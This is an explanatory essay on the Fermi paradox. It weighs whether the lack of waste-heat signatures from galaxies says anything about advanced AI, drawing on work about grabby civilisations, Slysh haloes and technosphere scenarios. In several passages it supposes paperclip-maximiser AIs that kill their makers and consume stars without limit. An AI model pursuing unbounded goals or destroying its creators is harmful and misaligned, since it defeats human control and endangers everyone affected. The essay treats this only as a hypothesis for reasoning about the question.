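In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that humanity is probably alone in the Milky Way, because any spacefaring species would have filled the galaxy by now. Wright and colleagues calculate that filling it would take less than a billion years, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old. Even a ship travelling at one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, roughly the speed of today's fastest outbound probes, would cross the galaxy in about a billion years.

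If technological life is rare, that would explain both the silence nearby and the lack of galaxies glowing with waste heat, without assuming anything about how aliens behave. The weakness of this explanation is that we can't judge how rare such life is from our own example, since we would find ourselves on a planet that had produced it however rare such planets were. If nobody within view has ever built an advanced AI, the sky contains no evidence about what such machines usually do.

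### If growth usually stops

In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum argued that exponential growth may not be sustainable for any intelligent civilisation. Civilisations that tried it would collapse, and those that survived would grow slowly or not at all. Earth's limited ability to shed waste heat gives this some support, at least for species that keep their industry on one planet.

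Wright and colleagues object that many such explanations rest on a "monocultural fallacy", the assumption that every species behaves the same way, when a single exception could fill a galaxy. The objection is strong against explanations based on taste, such as a general dislike of travel, and weaker against a physical obstacle that every species faces. But expansion need not be exponential. A species that settled one new star every thousand years, and whose colonies each settled only one more, would spread slowly but have billions of years to do it.

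*Projections of Earth's technosphere* suggests that advanced AI might make a civilisation so efficient that it could keep developing without using ever more energy. That would suit an AI with a bounded goal, but a paperclip maximiser would use the same efficiency to make more paperclips from each joule and would keep collecting energy. If growth does stop nearly everywhere, then hardly any species can have built a maximiser that got out of control. This would be the most reassuring explanation for anyone worried about AI, but the absence of visible Dyson swarms alone gives no reason to prefer it to the explanation that technological civilisations are rare.

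### If growth is hard to see

Some civilisations might use plenty of energy by our standards and still be invisible to surveys like these. Another paper, *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, by Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis, examines which of the ten scenarios for Earth's future a distant astronomer could detect. One of the hardest to detect is Deus Ex Machina, the AI scenario with the highest energy use, in which Earth's atmosphere has returned to its state before farming. Seeing anything artificial there might take a visiting probe or a telescope that uses a star's gravity as a lens.

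A very large user of energy might also be too cold for existing searches to detect. *If Alien Civilizations Use Hyper-Efficient Computers* (Koberlein, 2026) describes a proposal by the astronomer Michael Garrett to look for "Slysh haloes", wide clouds of computers around a star, running at 5 to 30 K. He named them after V. I. Slysh, an earlier advocate of cold technology. At the Landauer limit, a computer at 10 K does 30 times as much computation per joule as one at 300 K. The halo would glow in the far infrared or at slightly longer, submillimetre wavelengths, where WISE could not detect it. Existing telescopes such as ALMA, an array in Chile, should be barely able to detect the best possible halo from 100 light years away. Natural debris around stars glows at similar wavelengths, but a halo would probably emit in a narrower band.

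Starting the search would be inexpensive because archives already hold suitable observations. It is unclear whether anyone would build a halo, because a complete swarm at 10 K needs about 800,000 times the area of one at 300 K. A halo makes most sense for a civilisation that has far more material than it needs to capture its star's light.

A paperclip maximiser could become hard to see once it had turned its stars into paperclips, because it would then need little energy. But dismantling a star like the Sun using the star's own light as the energy source takes at least 30 million years, and the waste heat would be visible throughout. Afterwards the galaxy would have mass but no stars. Griffith and colleagues checked a set of galaxies that contain hydrogen gas but no visible stars, and found no infrared glow. The presence of gas also suggests that no maximiser has been there, since it would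 have used the hydrogen.

### If expanders have not reached us

Hanson and three co-authors proposed in 2021 that some civilisations are "grabby", meaning that they spread at a large fraction of the speed of light, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Species like ours can therefore appear only where grabby civilisations have not yet arrived.

Fast expansion also leaves little time to see a civilisation coming. If one starts a billion light years away and spreads at 90 percent of the speed of light, its light takes a billion years to reach us and its probes arrive about 110 million years later, ignoring the expansion of the universe. At half the speed of light, we would have a billion years of warning. Hanson's group fitted a model to the timing of life on Earth and the fact that we see no occupied regions. They estimated that grabby civilisations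 already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

Under the model, unlimited expansion could be common among the civilisations that matter most and the sky would still look empty. However, the empty sky is one of the model's inputs, so it can't also confirm the model. The model also depends on fast expansion. Civilisations that filled their own galaxies and stayed there would be easy to spot, and the WISE survey is evidence against them. Grabby civilisations could well be AIs, since machines tolerate long journeys better than people do, and nothing in the model makes runaway maximisers less likely.

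### Whether AI could explain the empty sky

Some people suggest that we see no other civilisations because they build AI and it destroys them. This explanation works only if the AI stops soon afterwards. A paperclip maximiser that killed its makers would go on to use their star and then others, so it would be at least as visible as they would have been. In *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox*, Tomaswick (2026) reports a different suggestion, that aliens have left cosmic exploration to superintelligent AI. That would explain the lack of visible Dyson swarms only if the AIs used little energy, because machines give off waste heat too.

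How much the searches should change someone's view of AI depends on how common they think technological life is. A reader who starts with even odds that technological life is common and, independently, even odds that advanced AIs usually expand without limit has four equally likely combinations to consider. If common life with expanding AIs would have produced glowing galaxies, the searches eliminate that combination, and the chance that AIs usually expand falls from one half to one third. For a reader who was already 90 percent sure that technological life is rare, it falls only from 50 to 47 percent.
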